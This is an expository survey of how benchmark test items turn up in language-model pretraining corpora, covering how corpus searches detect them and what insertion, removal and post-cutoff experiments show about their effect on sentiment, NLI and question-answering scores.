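Benchmark answers can get into a corpus even if nobody uploads the dataset. IMDb shows a star rating beside many reviews, and the labels in the IMDb dataset come from those ratings, so a copy of the web page can contain both the review and its answer. C4 probably lost most of the ratings, because its filters delete lines with fewer than three words. In SQuAD, the passage always contains the answer, so contamination depends on whether the question appears as well.

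### How a corpus search works

Reading a corpus of a trillion words for every test item would take far too long, so researchers build an index first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the corpus is "the film was the best film", with its words numbered 1 to 6, the order is "best film" (5), "film" (6), "film was the best film" (2), "the best film" (4), "the film was the best film" (1) and "was the best film" (3). All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. The entries that start with "film" are 6 and 2, so the count is two.

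The program finds where such a run begins and ends by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram covers four open corpora with 5 trillion tokens in all, and counts a phrase of any length in RedPajama in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, several times the size of the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed index 44% the size of the text, which made it possible to search 46 terabytes.

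These searches find only exact sequences, so they miss paraphrases. A search for "Stopped charging after two weeks" will not find "It quit charging after a fortnight". These misses matter because fine-tuning a model on rephrased test items can significantly affect its score, according to work cited in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024).

Exact matching also gives false positives, since short sentences recur by chance. Liu, Min and colleagues ask whether an identical sentence in the training data is contamination or a quotation that would also appear in real use. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced another open corpus, argues that a general rule for contamination is hard to write because the concept is partly subjective and test items are formatted differently across tasks.

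### Sentiment and inference benchmarks

Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for GLUE's test inputs, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They found 11.0% of the SST sentences, 15.2% of the MNLI premises and 14.2% of the MNLI hypotheses.

Crowdworkers wrote the MNLI hypotheses for the dataset, so a hypothesis can be in C4 only if someone put the dataset online or someone else happened to write the same sentence. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, helped distinguish these cases by counting a match only if all the inputs of a test item, such as a premise and its hypothesis, appeared in the same document. By this criterion, about 1.7% of MNLI test items matched in C4. For RTE, Dodge and colleagues had found 6.0% of first sentences and 10.8% of second sentences, but only 0.2% of pairs had both sentences in the same document. Most of the single-sentence matches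 are therefore probably coincidences, or premises in the web pages they came from.

The table shows the percentage of test items that Elazar and colleagues found in four corpora.

| Test set | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched half | 1.65 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| SNLI | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| SciTail | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| PAWS | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
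| RTE | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 67.47 |
| SICK | 0.31 | 0.18 | 4.79 | 52.61 |
| SQuAD-style questions, *New York Times* | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD-style questions, Amazon | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RedPajama, a public corpus modelled on the training data of Meta's first LLaMA, contains most of RTE and SICK. A good score on either set is therefore weak evidence of generalization for a model pretrained on RedPajama. Pythia was pretrained on the Pile, which contains almost none of RTE, so memorized test pairs probably don't explain the RTE results that Mosbach and colleagues got with Pythia.

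Elazar and colleagues did not check for labels, because their format varies ("entailment" in one copy, "0" in another). They also left out most sentiment datasets, because a single review can appear on the web independently of the dataset, so finding it would not show that the pretraining data contains the dataset. Their search therefore largely omits the benchmarks where it matters most whether a model was exposed to the test itself or only to its domain.

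To look for labels, Dodge and colleagues found copies of many GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets on GitHub, searched the unfiltered snapshot behind C4 for phrases chosen from each, and read the matching documents. None was a copy of a dataset. This result covers only those phrases and one snapshot from 2019. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), which collects findings from many contributors, lists SICK, PAWS and SuperGLUE among the evaluation sets found in common pretraining corpora. It includes any set with a match rate above zero, so the list alone doesn't show how much of each set the corpora contain.

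### SQuAD passages

QNLI, a GLUE task built from SQuAD, asks whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question. Dodge and colleagues found 53.6% of its sentences but only 1.8% of its questions in C4, a corpus used for pretraining.

Xu and colleagues measured how many of 1,000 SQuAD passages appear in newer corpora. They slid a 50-character window along each passage, one word at a time, and called the passage "dirty" if at least 80% of the windows occurred somewhere in the corpus. The share of dirty passages was 2.8% in the Pile, 40.1% in DCLM-baseline (a filtered collection of web pages up to 2022), 2.7% in a Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025, and 33.0% in the next snapshot they searched.

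The Pile's low rate is odd, since it includes a copy of Wikipedia. Editors have probably changed the articles since SQuAD's makers copied them, or the two copies are formatted differently. A few small changes can stop a passage from counting as dirty. A passage of 120 words has roughly 110 windows, and changing one word alters about nine of them. Three changes far apart alter about 27, which leaves 75% of the windows intact, too few for the passage to count as dirty. A model could therefore have read nearly all of the articles in another version despite a rate of 2.8%.

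A looser rule gives the opposite result. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, flags an item if any 13 consecutive words of it occur in the pretraining data. The rule flagged more than 90% of the items in SQuAD 2, a later version of SQuAD. In every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the passage was in the training data but the question and answer were not.

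Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the dirty items from all 24 of their benchmarks. The question and correct answer appeared exactly as in the benchmark for 82.6% of these items in DCLM-baseline and 58% in the January 2025 snapshot. We can probably learn little about SQuAD from these figures, because Xu and colleagues searched for its passages, not its questions. Many of the dirty items came from multiple-choice exams, which people often post online with an answer key.

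Newer audits have mostly moved on to such exams. *FLUX* (2026) reports a search of about 62 million documents for nine benchmarks, none of which covers sentiment, NLI or SQuAD. Only 243 documents matched, about four in a million, but the share of documents that match can be tiny even when the corpus contains many test items. The 117 documents that matched the exam benchmark MMLU contained 322 matches.

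### Whether a match raises the score

To estimate the effect of exposure, researchers remove the flagged items and score the model on the rest:

estimated gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the unflagged items.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 flagged items and 67.5% on the other 800. Its overall score is 70%, so the estimated gain is 2.5 points.

The flagged items may be easier for reasons unrelated to memory. In the GPT-3 analysis, the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, was 3 points lower on the unflagged items. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar decrease. The researchers suspect that the items crowdworkers copied from web pages were easier.

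Singh and colleagues compared matching rules by the size of the gain each one detected, using 13 benchmarks and seven models. The best rule counted only the longest matching stretch of an item. Rules that required matches longer than eight tokens, or more than one occurrence in the corpus, missed items whose exposure had benefited the models. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers have underestimated the effect of exposure. However, choosing the rule and threshold that produce the largest gain tends to exaggerate it, since some of the differences are due to chance. Their benchmarks included trivia and commonsense questions, but not SQuAD or any sentiment or NLI set.

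*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) applies a similar analysis to Meta's models. With low thresholds, many SQuAD items counted as contaminated, but the estimated gain from contamination was zero. For Natural Questions, 52% of the items counted as contaminated, with almost no effect on the score. The gains were large for PIQA and HellaSwag, where the model chooses between solutions or endings. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) also found uneven effects across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy was higher on contaminated items in HellaSwag, but contamination had little effect in MMLU.

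### Models with private training data

Outsiders can't search the pretraining data of GPT-4 or Claude. The open-source report used a web search engine and Common Crawl's index instead, but neither covers private data, and search engines limit query length, which rules out searching for long reading passages.

Singh and colleagues describe several other methods, which infer exposure from the model's behaviour. One is to give the model the beginning of a test item and check whether it reproduces the rest. Another is to check the probabilities the model assigns to the least likely words in a text, which should be fairly high if it was trained on that text. In a third, GPT-4 writes slightly altered versions of an item, and the model under test has to pick out the original. The last compares the probability the model assigns to a whole dataset in its published order with the probabilities it assigns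 to shuffled orders.

The shuffling method has a known false alarm rate if the dataset's order is arbitrary. In that case, a model that wasn't trained on the dataset is no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order than to any random shuffle, so the chance that the published order beats 99 shuffles is 1 in 100. SQuAD breaks this assumption because its questions are grouped by article, and related questions are more predictable to any model when they are together. The method would also miss IMDb reviews that were in the training data as separate web pages, since those pages don't follow the dataset's order.

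For methods that judge one text at a time, the error rates are harder to establish. Let t be the percentage of texts the model has read that a method flags, a the percentage of unread texts it flags by mistake, and f the percentage of the benchmark it flags. The share of the benchmark that the model has read is then

x = (f − a) / (t − a).

Suppose a test for whether a model was trained on a text flags 20% of the texts in its training data, 10% of the texts outside it, and 15% of the texts in a benchmark. These rates imply that half the benchmark was in the training data. If the false positive rate is actually 15% instead of 10%, none of it was. Text that is predictable, such as a standard opening sentence on Wikipedia, raises the false positive rate even if the model was never trained on it. Measuring the true and false positive rates requires texts known to be in the training data and texts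 known to be outside it, and for a closed model only the developer can supply both.

Singh and colleagues, citing Duan and colleagues (2024), judge that methods of this kind do not detect contamination accurately. Boglioni and colleagues tried two such methods on OPT and OLMo2, and the results were mostly inconclusive.

### The argument that these benchmarks are no longer out-of-domain

The usual sources of out-of-domain tests are large public websites, including Wikipedia, Amazon, IMDb, Reddit and the *New York Times*. Miller and colleagues built their newspaper questions to test models on text from outside Wikipedia, but Elazar and colleagues found that the *New York Times* has more pages in C4 than any other website. Larger corpora cover even more of the web. The English part of mC4, a successor to C4, has 2.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as the Pile. A model trained on this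 much text has probably seen examples from every domain in BOSS or GLUE-X.

A test can also lose its novelty after publication. None of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, matched text in the Pile or DCLM-baseline, but 0.9% matched text in the January 2025 snapshot and 2.0% matched text in the next one. HANS, ANLI and the question sets of Miller and colleagues have been public for much longer than GPQA.

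On this view, "out-of-domain" describes only how a test relates to the examples in the prompt, as Yuan and colleagues partly conceded about BOSS. A prompted model may lose little accuracy between two domains because it has already read both kinds of text, not because it can handle a kind it has never seen. The result would then poorly predict its accuracy on text absent from the web.

### Reading a domain and learning a task

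The reply is that unlabelled text teaches a model about P(X) but much less about P(Y | X), which includes what "neutral" means in a dataset and how long its annotated spans are.

GPT-3's results support this reply. Its training data included a great deal of Wikipedia, and the passages in the first round of ANLI come from Wikipedia, yet GPT-3 did little better than chance on ANLI even with examples in its prompt. But ANLI's writers chose items that fooled other models, so its difficulty may have hidden a benefit from familiar text. In a less extreme case, Agarwal and Nenkova's newspaper classifiers, built on BERT and RoBERTa, lost accuracy over time on text from years that the models' pretraining covered.

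Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested whether models do better on text that resembles their pretraining data. They first kept the task the same and varied the language. In one task, the model had to decide which of two Stack Exchange forums a post came from, and they translated the English posts into other languages. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights did worse on the translations, which were less similar to its mostly English pretraining data, the Pile.

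The relationship mostly disappeared when they compared different tasks. They used six measures of similarity, including shared word pairs and the distance between embeddings, on multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite. None of the 30 correlations with accuracy was significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest, −0.67 between accuracy and the difference in word-pair frequencies, had the expected sign and came from the best model, so a study with more tasks might find an effect. An individual test item's similarity to the closest document in C4 also did not predict whether T5 with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on GLUE, labelled the item correctly.

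Yauney and colleagues then asked Pythia a different question about the Stack Exchange posts, whether each was posted before or after noon. The posts were as similar to the Pile as before, but the model did no better than guessing. Similarity to the pretraining data doesn't help when the model can't work out the label from the text. This example is extreme, because a post rarely contains any clue to the time of day, whereas a review nearly always contains clues to its sentiment.

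The two sides disagree about how to interpret the missing correlation. Yauney and colleagues acknowledge that all of GLUE and BIG-bench Lite may be so similar to C4 and the Pile that the remaining differences are too small to matter. In that case, the missing correlation would fit both the claim that these benchmarks are already inside the pretraining distribution and the claim that exposure doesn't matter. Distinguishing between these claims requires changing a model's pretraining data while keeping the test the same.

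## Experiments that control what a model has already seen

Finding a test in a pretraining corpus does not show that exposure to it raised the model's score. Singh and colleagues looked for 13 benchmarks in the corpus used to train Meta's first LLaMA. For 8 of them, their best matching rule flagged on average more than half the test items as present. But a model may score higher on flagged items because they are easier, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports many matches for SQuAD with no gain in score. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers have to control which test items the model sees in training.

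Researchers can pretrain the same model twice, with and without a certain text, and give both copies the same test. They can also split a test at random, add one part to the pretraining text, and compare the model's scores on the two parts. Because the split is random, the two parts should be about equally hard.

### Adding test items to the pretraining text

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) pretrained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with copies of a labelled dataset, labels included. They used SNLI and two versions of SST, one with two labels and one with five. From the five-label version, they drew 1,000 training sentences, 1,000 test sentences to insert into the pretraining data and 1,000 to hold back. They then fine-tuned the model on the training sentences and compared its accuracy on the inserted and held-back test sentences.

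They also measured memorization before fine-tuning, by hiding a sentence's label and checking whether the model could fill it in. With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of the five-label data, the model was about 60 points more accurate on inserted sentences than on held-back ones. After fine-tuning, the gap was almost 40 points. With 600 million tokens and 100 copies, the gap was 15 points before fine-tuning and below 1 point after. A model can therefore memorize an answer in pretraining and not use it after fine-tuning.

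The inserted sentences made up a large share of the mixture in the first experiment. If a sentence has 20 tokens, 200 copies of the 2,000 sentences come to 8 million tokens, or about an eighth of the mixture. With 100 copies, BERT Base gained 2 to 6 points when there was little Wikipedia text, and less as the researchers added more. BERT Large gained nothing until the Wikipedia text reached 300 million tokens, and at most 2 to 4 points after that. The pattern was roughly the same for all three datasets.

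Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, separated the effect of seeing a test's texts from the effect of seeing its answers. They pretrained three versions of the 124-million-weight GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. The table shows averages over three runs, with a prompt and no fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | SST accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
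|---|---|---|
| The Pile only | 48.34 | 9.07 |
| The Pile and the test texts | 54.89 | 9.78 |
| The Pile, the test texts, prompts and answers | 51.02 | 11.45 |

On SQuAD, the passages alone added 0.7 points and the answers added another 1.7. OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size scored 15.09, so its different pretraining helped more than the answers did. The sentiment scores are uninformative because 55.8% of the sentences were positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three versions.

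### Repetition, model size and forgetting

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested models on a mix of questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA. They kept 10,000 of the questions out of the pretraining text and inserted others, with answers, at random points in it. They varied the number of copies of each inserted question, the size of the model and the amount of other text. The table gives accuracy for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio DeepMind recommended in its study of the Chinchilla model.

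| Model size (weights) | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and 16 for the largest. More clean text reduced the gain. For the smallest model, the gain from 12 copies was 18 points at 40 tokens per weight but was undetectable at 300.

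In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions during one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After another 100 tokens of new text per weight, even 144 copies made no difference to accuracy. Some of the effect remained when the later training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens.

Forgetting also occurred in a larger model, a partly trained OLMo with 7 billion weights. Bordt and colleagues showed it four benchmarks four times each, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the forgetting experiment in which 144 copies still had a significant effect after the same amount of further training. The smallest number of copies also had a significant effect, but the numbers in between did not, which suggests that the remaining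 effects are close to the noise.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If a step shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate (the size of each update) and λ the decay setting, then the share of an earlier update that survives T steps is about

exp(−γλT).

When the learning rate times the weight decay (γλ) is 0.00001, 37% of an update's contribution to the weights survives 100,000 steps and less than 1% survives 500,000. Bordt and colleagues estimate from published settings, and an assumed λ for Llama 3, that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and that the largest Llama 3 has probably forgotten the first 10%. The estimate is rough because early text also influences the path of later training. In their experiments, models forgot faster than the formula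 implies.

Magar and Schwartz found the opposite effect of timing. Their model gained most, up to 17 points, from items in the first third of pretraining, and nothing from items in the last third. They lowered the learning rate steadily, so late items changed the weights very little. Their BERT was also trained on only about half a token per weight in that experiment, so it saw little new text that could make it forget the early items.

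*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gain carries over to similar problems. The researchers pretrained models of up to 344 million weights with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set and had them write out full solutions. Accuracy stayed near zero with up to about 10 copies and jumped to its ceiling at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to at most 0.04%. However, the models without exposure also solved almost nothing, so the experiment can't show whether a capable model would learn something general from seeing the solutions.

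Fine-tuning can also erase memorized answers. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for models that had seen more. A fine-tuned classifier may therefore keep less of what it memorized in pretraining than a prompted model, which would favour prompting in comparisons on benchmarks that appeared in the pretraining data.

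Developers can also expose a model to benchmark questions during fine-tuning, when there is little later training to dilute the effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six difficult benchmarks, most of them mathematical. The model averaged 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on about 14,000 examples that included three copies of every benchmark. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave a higher average than including the copies did, at 61.2%.

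### Removing a domain from the pretraining text

The insertion experiments show what happens when a model has seen the test itself. Most models tested on IMDb or Wikipedia have certainly seen text from those domains, whether or not they have seen the test. Measuring the effect of seeing the domain requires removing it from the pretraining data.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tests how removing sources from the pretraining text affects question answering. It sorts the Pile into nine groups of sources and pretrains nine models with 1.5 billion weights, each without one group, plus one on the whole Pile. All ten are fine-tuned on Natural Questions and tested on 27 other question-answering datasets in seven categories. The fine-tuning data are the same for every model, so differences in their scores come from the pretraining text.

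The table shows six of the nine removals. The scores are changes relative to the model trained on the whole Pile, and the last column is an unweighted average over the six categories that don't match the removed text.

| Text removed | Share of the Pile | Matching questions | Change on matching questions | Change on the other six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | Biomedical | −5.8 | −0.5 |
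| Common Crawl | 27% | Web | −6.2 | −5.0 |
| OpenWeb (another web collection) | 7% | Web | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | Wikipedia | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Books | 7% | Books | +1.0 | −3.7 |
| Academic papers | 13% | Academic | +2.2 | 0.0 |

Removing PubMed from the pretraining text gives the clearest evidence that exposure to a domain helps out-of-domain performance. The biomedical questions were a new domain relative to Natural Questions whether or not the pretraining text included PubMed. Without PubMed, that text also lacked much of their vocabulary and subject matter, and the biomedical score fell by 5.8. Apart from removing Common Crawl, no other removal changed this score by more than 1.2. The model without PubMed also lost 5.9 on common-sense questions, but that loss probably has little to do with biomedical text, because the model without code and mathematics lost 5.8 on the same questions.

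The other specialized sources mattered less for their own questions. Removing Wikipedia lowered the score on Wikipedia questions by only 1.3, and the model without academic papers did better on academic questions. The researchers suggest that the web pages and books cover many of the same topics, so removing a source doesn't remove all the text on its subject. Removing Common Crawl caused the largest losses, both on average (4.8) and on academic questions (5.9). The amount of text alone does not explain this, because removing the code and mathematics, 19% of the Pile, lowered the average score by only 0.1.

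The smaller changes are probably noise. Removing the social text, only about 1% of the Pile, lowered the score on web questions by 3.7 and raised it on academic questions by 3.5. Such a small amount of text is unlikely to have had both effects, and there was only one pretrained model for each removal. Only the drop in biomedical scores without PubMed and the broad drops without Common Crawl stand out clearly from variation of that size.

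The researchers also fine-tuned the models to recognize toxic text in several collections. Removing OpenWeb from the pretraining data lowered the combined score by 1.5, removing books lowered it by 1.3, and removing social text raised it by 0.1. Toxicity detection is the study's closest task to sentiment analysis. The results suggest that a classifier with plenty of labelled examples depends little on any one of these sources.

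### Tests that a model cannot have read

Outsiders can't remove text from a commercial model's pretraining data, but they can test the model on text written after that data was collected. However, newer questions may also be harder. The experiment with Qwen2.5 included the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest, among its benchmarks. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before the 2025 contest. After the small clean fine-tuning run, the model solved 29.2% of the 2024 problems and 21.7% of the 2025 ones. The gap may reflect exposure to the older problems or a harder 2025 contest. It may also be due to chance, since it amounts to about two problems out of 30.

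A second model whose pretraining text covers both periods can help separate the effect of new text from the effect of harder text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model scores 80% on questions from before its cutoff and 70% on later ones, while a newer model whose pretraining text could have included both sets scores 88% and 84%. The newer model's 4-point drop estimates how much harder the later questions are, which leaves 6 points of the older model's 10-point drop to attribute to lack of exposure. This assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much more capable.

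Human answers can serve as the reference instead. On Miller and colleagues' new Wikipedia questions, which use new text from a familiar source, people lost more points than models did, so the questions' extra difficulty accounts for the models' entire loss. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test, even after full fine-tuning on recent examples.

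Researchers can also change one rule of a familiar task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* and stated the new rule in the prompt. The invented languages of Ghosh and colleagues also had altered rules, but the models got no hint of the change. The table shows some of Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-4, which they asked to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Score | Altered rule | Score |
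|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | 98.2 | Base 9 | 38.6 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly fit common sense | 98.8 | Premises contradict common sense | 82.7 |
| Work out what a program prints | Lists count from 0 | 73.5 | Lists count from 1 | 24.8 |
| Find a sentence's subject and verb | English word order | 76.0 | Five other word orders | 66.0 to 70.0 |
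| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | 87.8 | Knights and bishops swapped | 53.6 |

To check that a model understood the new rule, Wu and colleagues also asked it easier questions about the rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of those right, so misunderstanding the rule explains little of its drop in accuracy on addition.

The altered task may still be harder, since Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10. But by that argument base 8 should be harder still, and GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8. Programmers use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9, so familiarity fits these scores better than difficulty does. Sixteen solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score in base 9 to 88.4%, which recovered most of the loss without changing the model's weights.

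The second row of the table is the closest to NLI. Given the premises "All birds are mammals" and "A robin is a bird", a model should accept the conclusion that a robin is a mammal. The 16-point loss amounts to 13 of 81 test items, and the other three models in the study lost between 15 and 23 points. All four were right more often when their own judgment of whether the conclusion was true matched the correct label. Plausibility is a spurious cue here, and the models could have picked it up from pretraining text in which most statements are true.

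These scores come from 2023 models, so they are poor evidence about current models. They may also understate the effect of unfamiliar rules, since some of the altered versions, including rotated drawings and the chess variant, exist online.

### Measuring unfamiliarity inside the model

A fourth design looks for signs of unfamiliar text in the model's internal activity. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token) into thousands of separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. From an activation x, the network computes feature strengths z and then rebuilds the activation from them:

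z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz.

W, b and D hold the network's learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. During training, the network learns to make x̂ close to x while keeping z small. Text unlike its training text should activate more features, leave a larger error, or both. Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs in one score:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

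Here s is the median error on the training text, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. Rare features raise the score most. A feature active on 1% of examples gets a weight of log 99, about 4.6, while one active on half of them gets a weight of 0.

They first tested this on a model whose pretraining text they controlled completely, a small GPT-2 pretrained on TinyStories, which is a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. They then added typing errors to stories the model had not seen. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the number of errors, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had one. The average energy score rose less, from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half the words had errors.

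In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues added typing errors to MMLU questions. Errors in 5% of words lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Accuracy fell somewhat less on a version of MMLU built to avoid contamination, so memorized questions may account for part of the drop.

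The link to unfamiliarity is weaker for these larger models. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of words contained errors and only 6 more when the share rose to 75%, so its accuracy did not fall steadily as the text moved further from normal. Web text is full of typing errors, so Llama's pretraining text contained many of them. The sparse autoencoder for Llama was trained on chatbot conversations, so its score measures distance from those conversations, not from Llama's pretraining text. Typing errors also remove information, which makes a question harder for any reader.

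Suresh and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD and on a new domain, Spoken-SQuAD, whose passages contain wrong or split words introduced by speech recognition. The model gave exactly the right answer to 60.0% of the questions with clean passages and 49.5% with transcribed ones. Fine-tuning the model to make its features on transcribed passages resemble those on clean ones raised the scores to 67.9% and 58.3%. The gap between the two scores shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6, so the method mostly made the model better at both versions, though the paper emphasizes that the fine-tuned model's score on transcribed passages nearly reaches the original model's score on clean ones. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to remove, because a transcript can garble the answer itself.

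The energy score also hardly correlates (below 0.09 in absolute value) with the Mahalanobis distance that Uppaal and colleagues used to detect foreign text. A text can therefore be unfamiliar by one measure and ordinary by the other. Neither measure shows whether the model has read a text before.

### What each design attributes to exposure

Only the insertion and removal experiments measure the effect of exposure directly. The table lists their results by task and level of exposure.

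| The pretraining text contains | Sentiment | NLI | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test texts with answers | Up to almost 40 points with 200 copies, below 1 point with much more clean text (Magar and Schwartz) | Mostly 2 to 6 points with 100 copies, less or nothing in some conditions (Magar and Schwartz) | 2.4 points of F1 on SQuAD from one copy (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Test texts without answers | No usable result | Not tested | 0.7 points of F1 on SQuAD (Jiang and colleagues) |
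| Text from the same domain | Not tested | Not tested | 5.8 for biomedical questions, little or nothing for Wikipedia and academic ones (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*) |

None of these studies covers sentiment, NLI and question answering together, and none measures how much exposure reduces the drop in scores between two domains, since the removal study reports only changes in out-of-domain scores.

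These results place some limits on how much exposure can explain the robustness of large models. Training on repeated answers can produce nearly any score, but the effect fades when a model then trains on enough other text. In question answering, familiarity with a domain added a few points, and models still answered many questions about domains that researchers had removed from the training data. GPT-4 kept most of its accuracy on logic problems when the premises contradicted common sense, but lost most of its accuracy on addition when the numbers were in base 9.

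For sentiment, the missing experiment would compare three models: one pretrained with product reviews and tweets, one without the tweets, and one without either. Researchers would fine-tune all three on the same labelled product reviews and test them on both reviews and tweets. They would also fine-tune a fourth model on tweets to measure the target drop.
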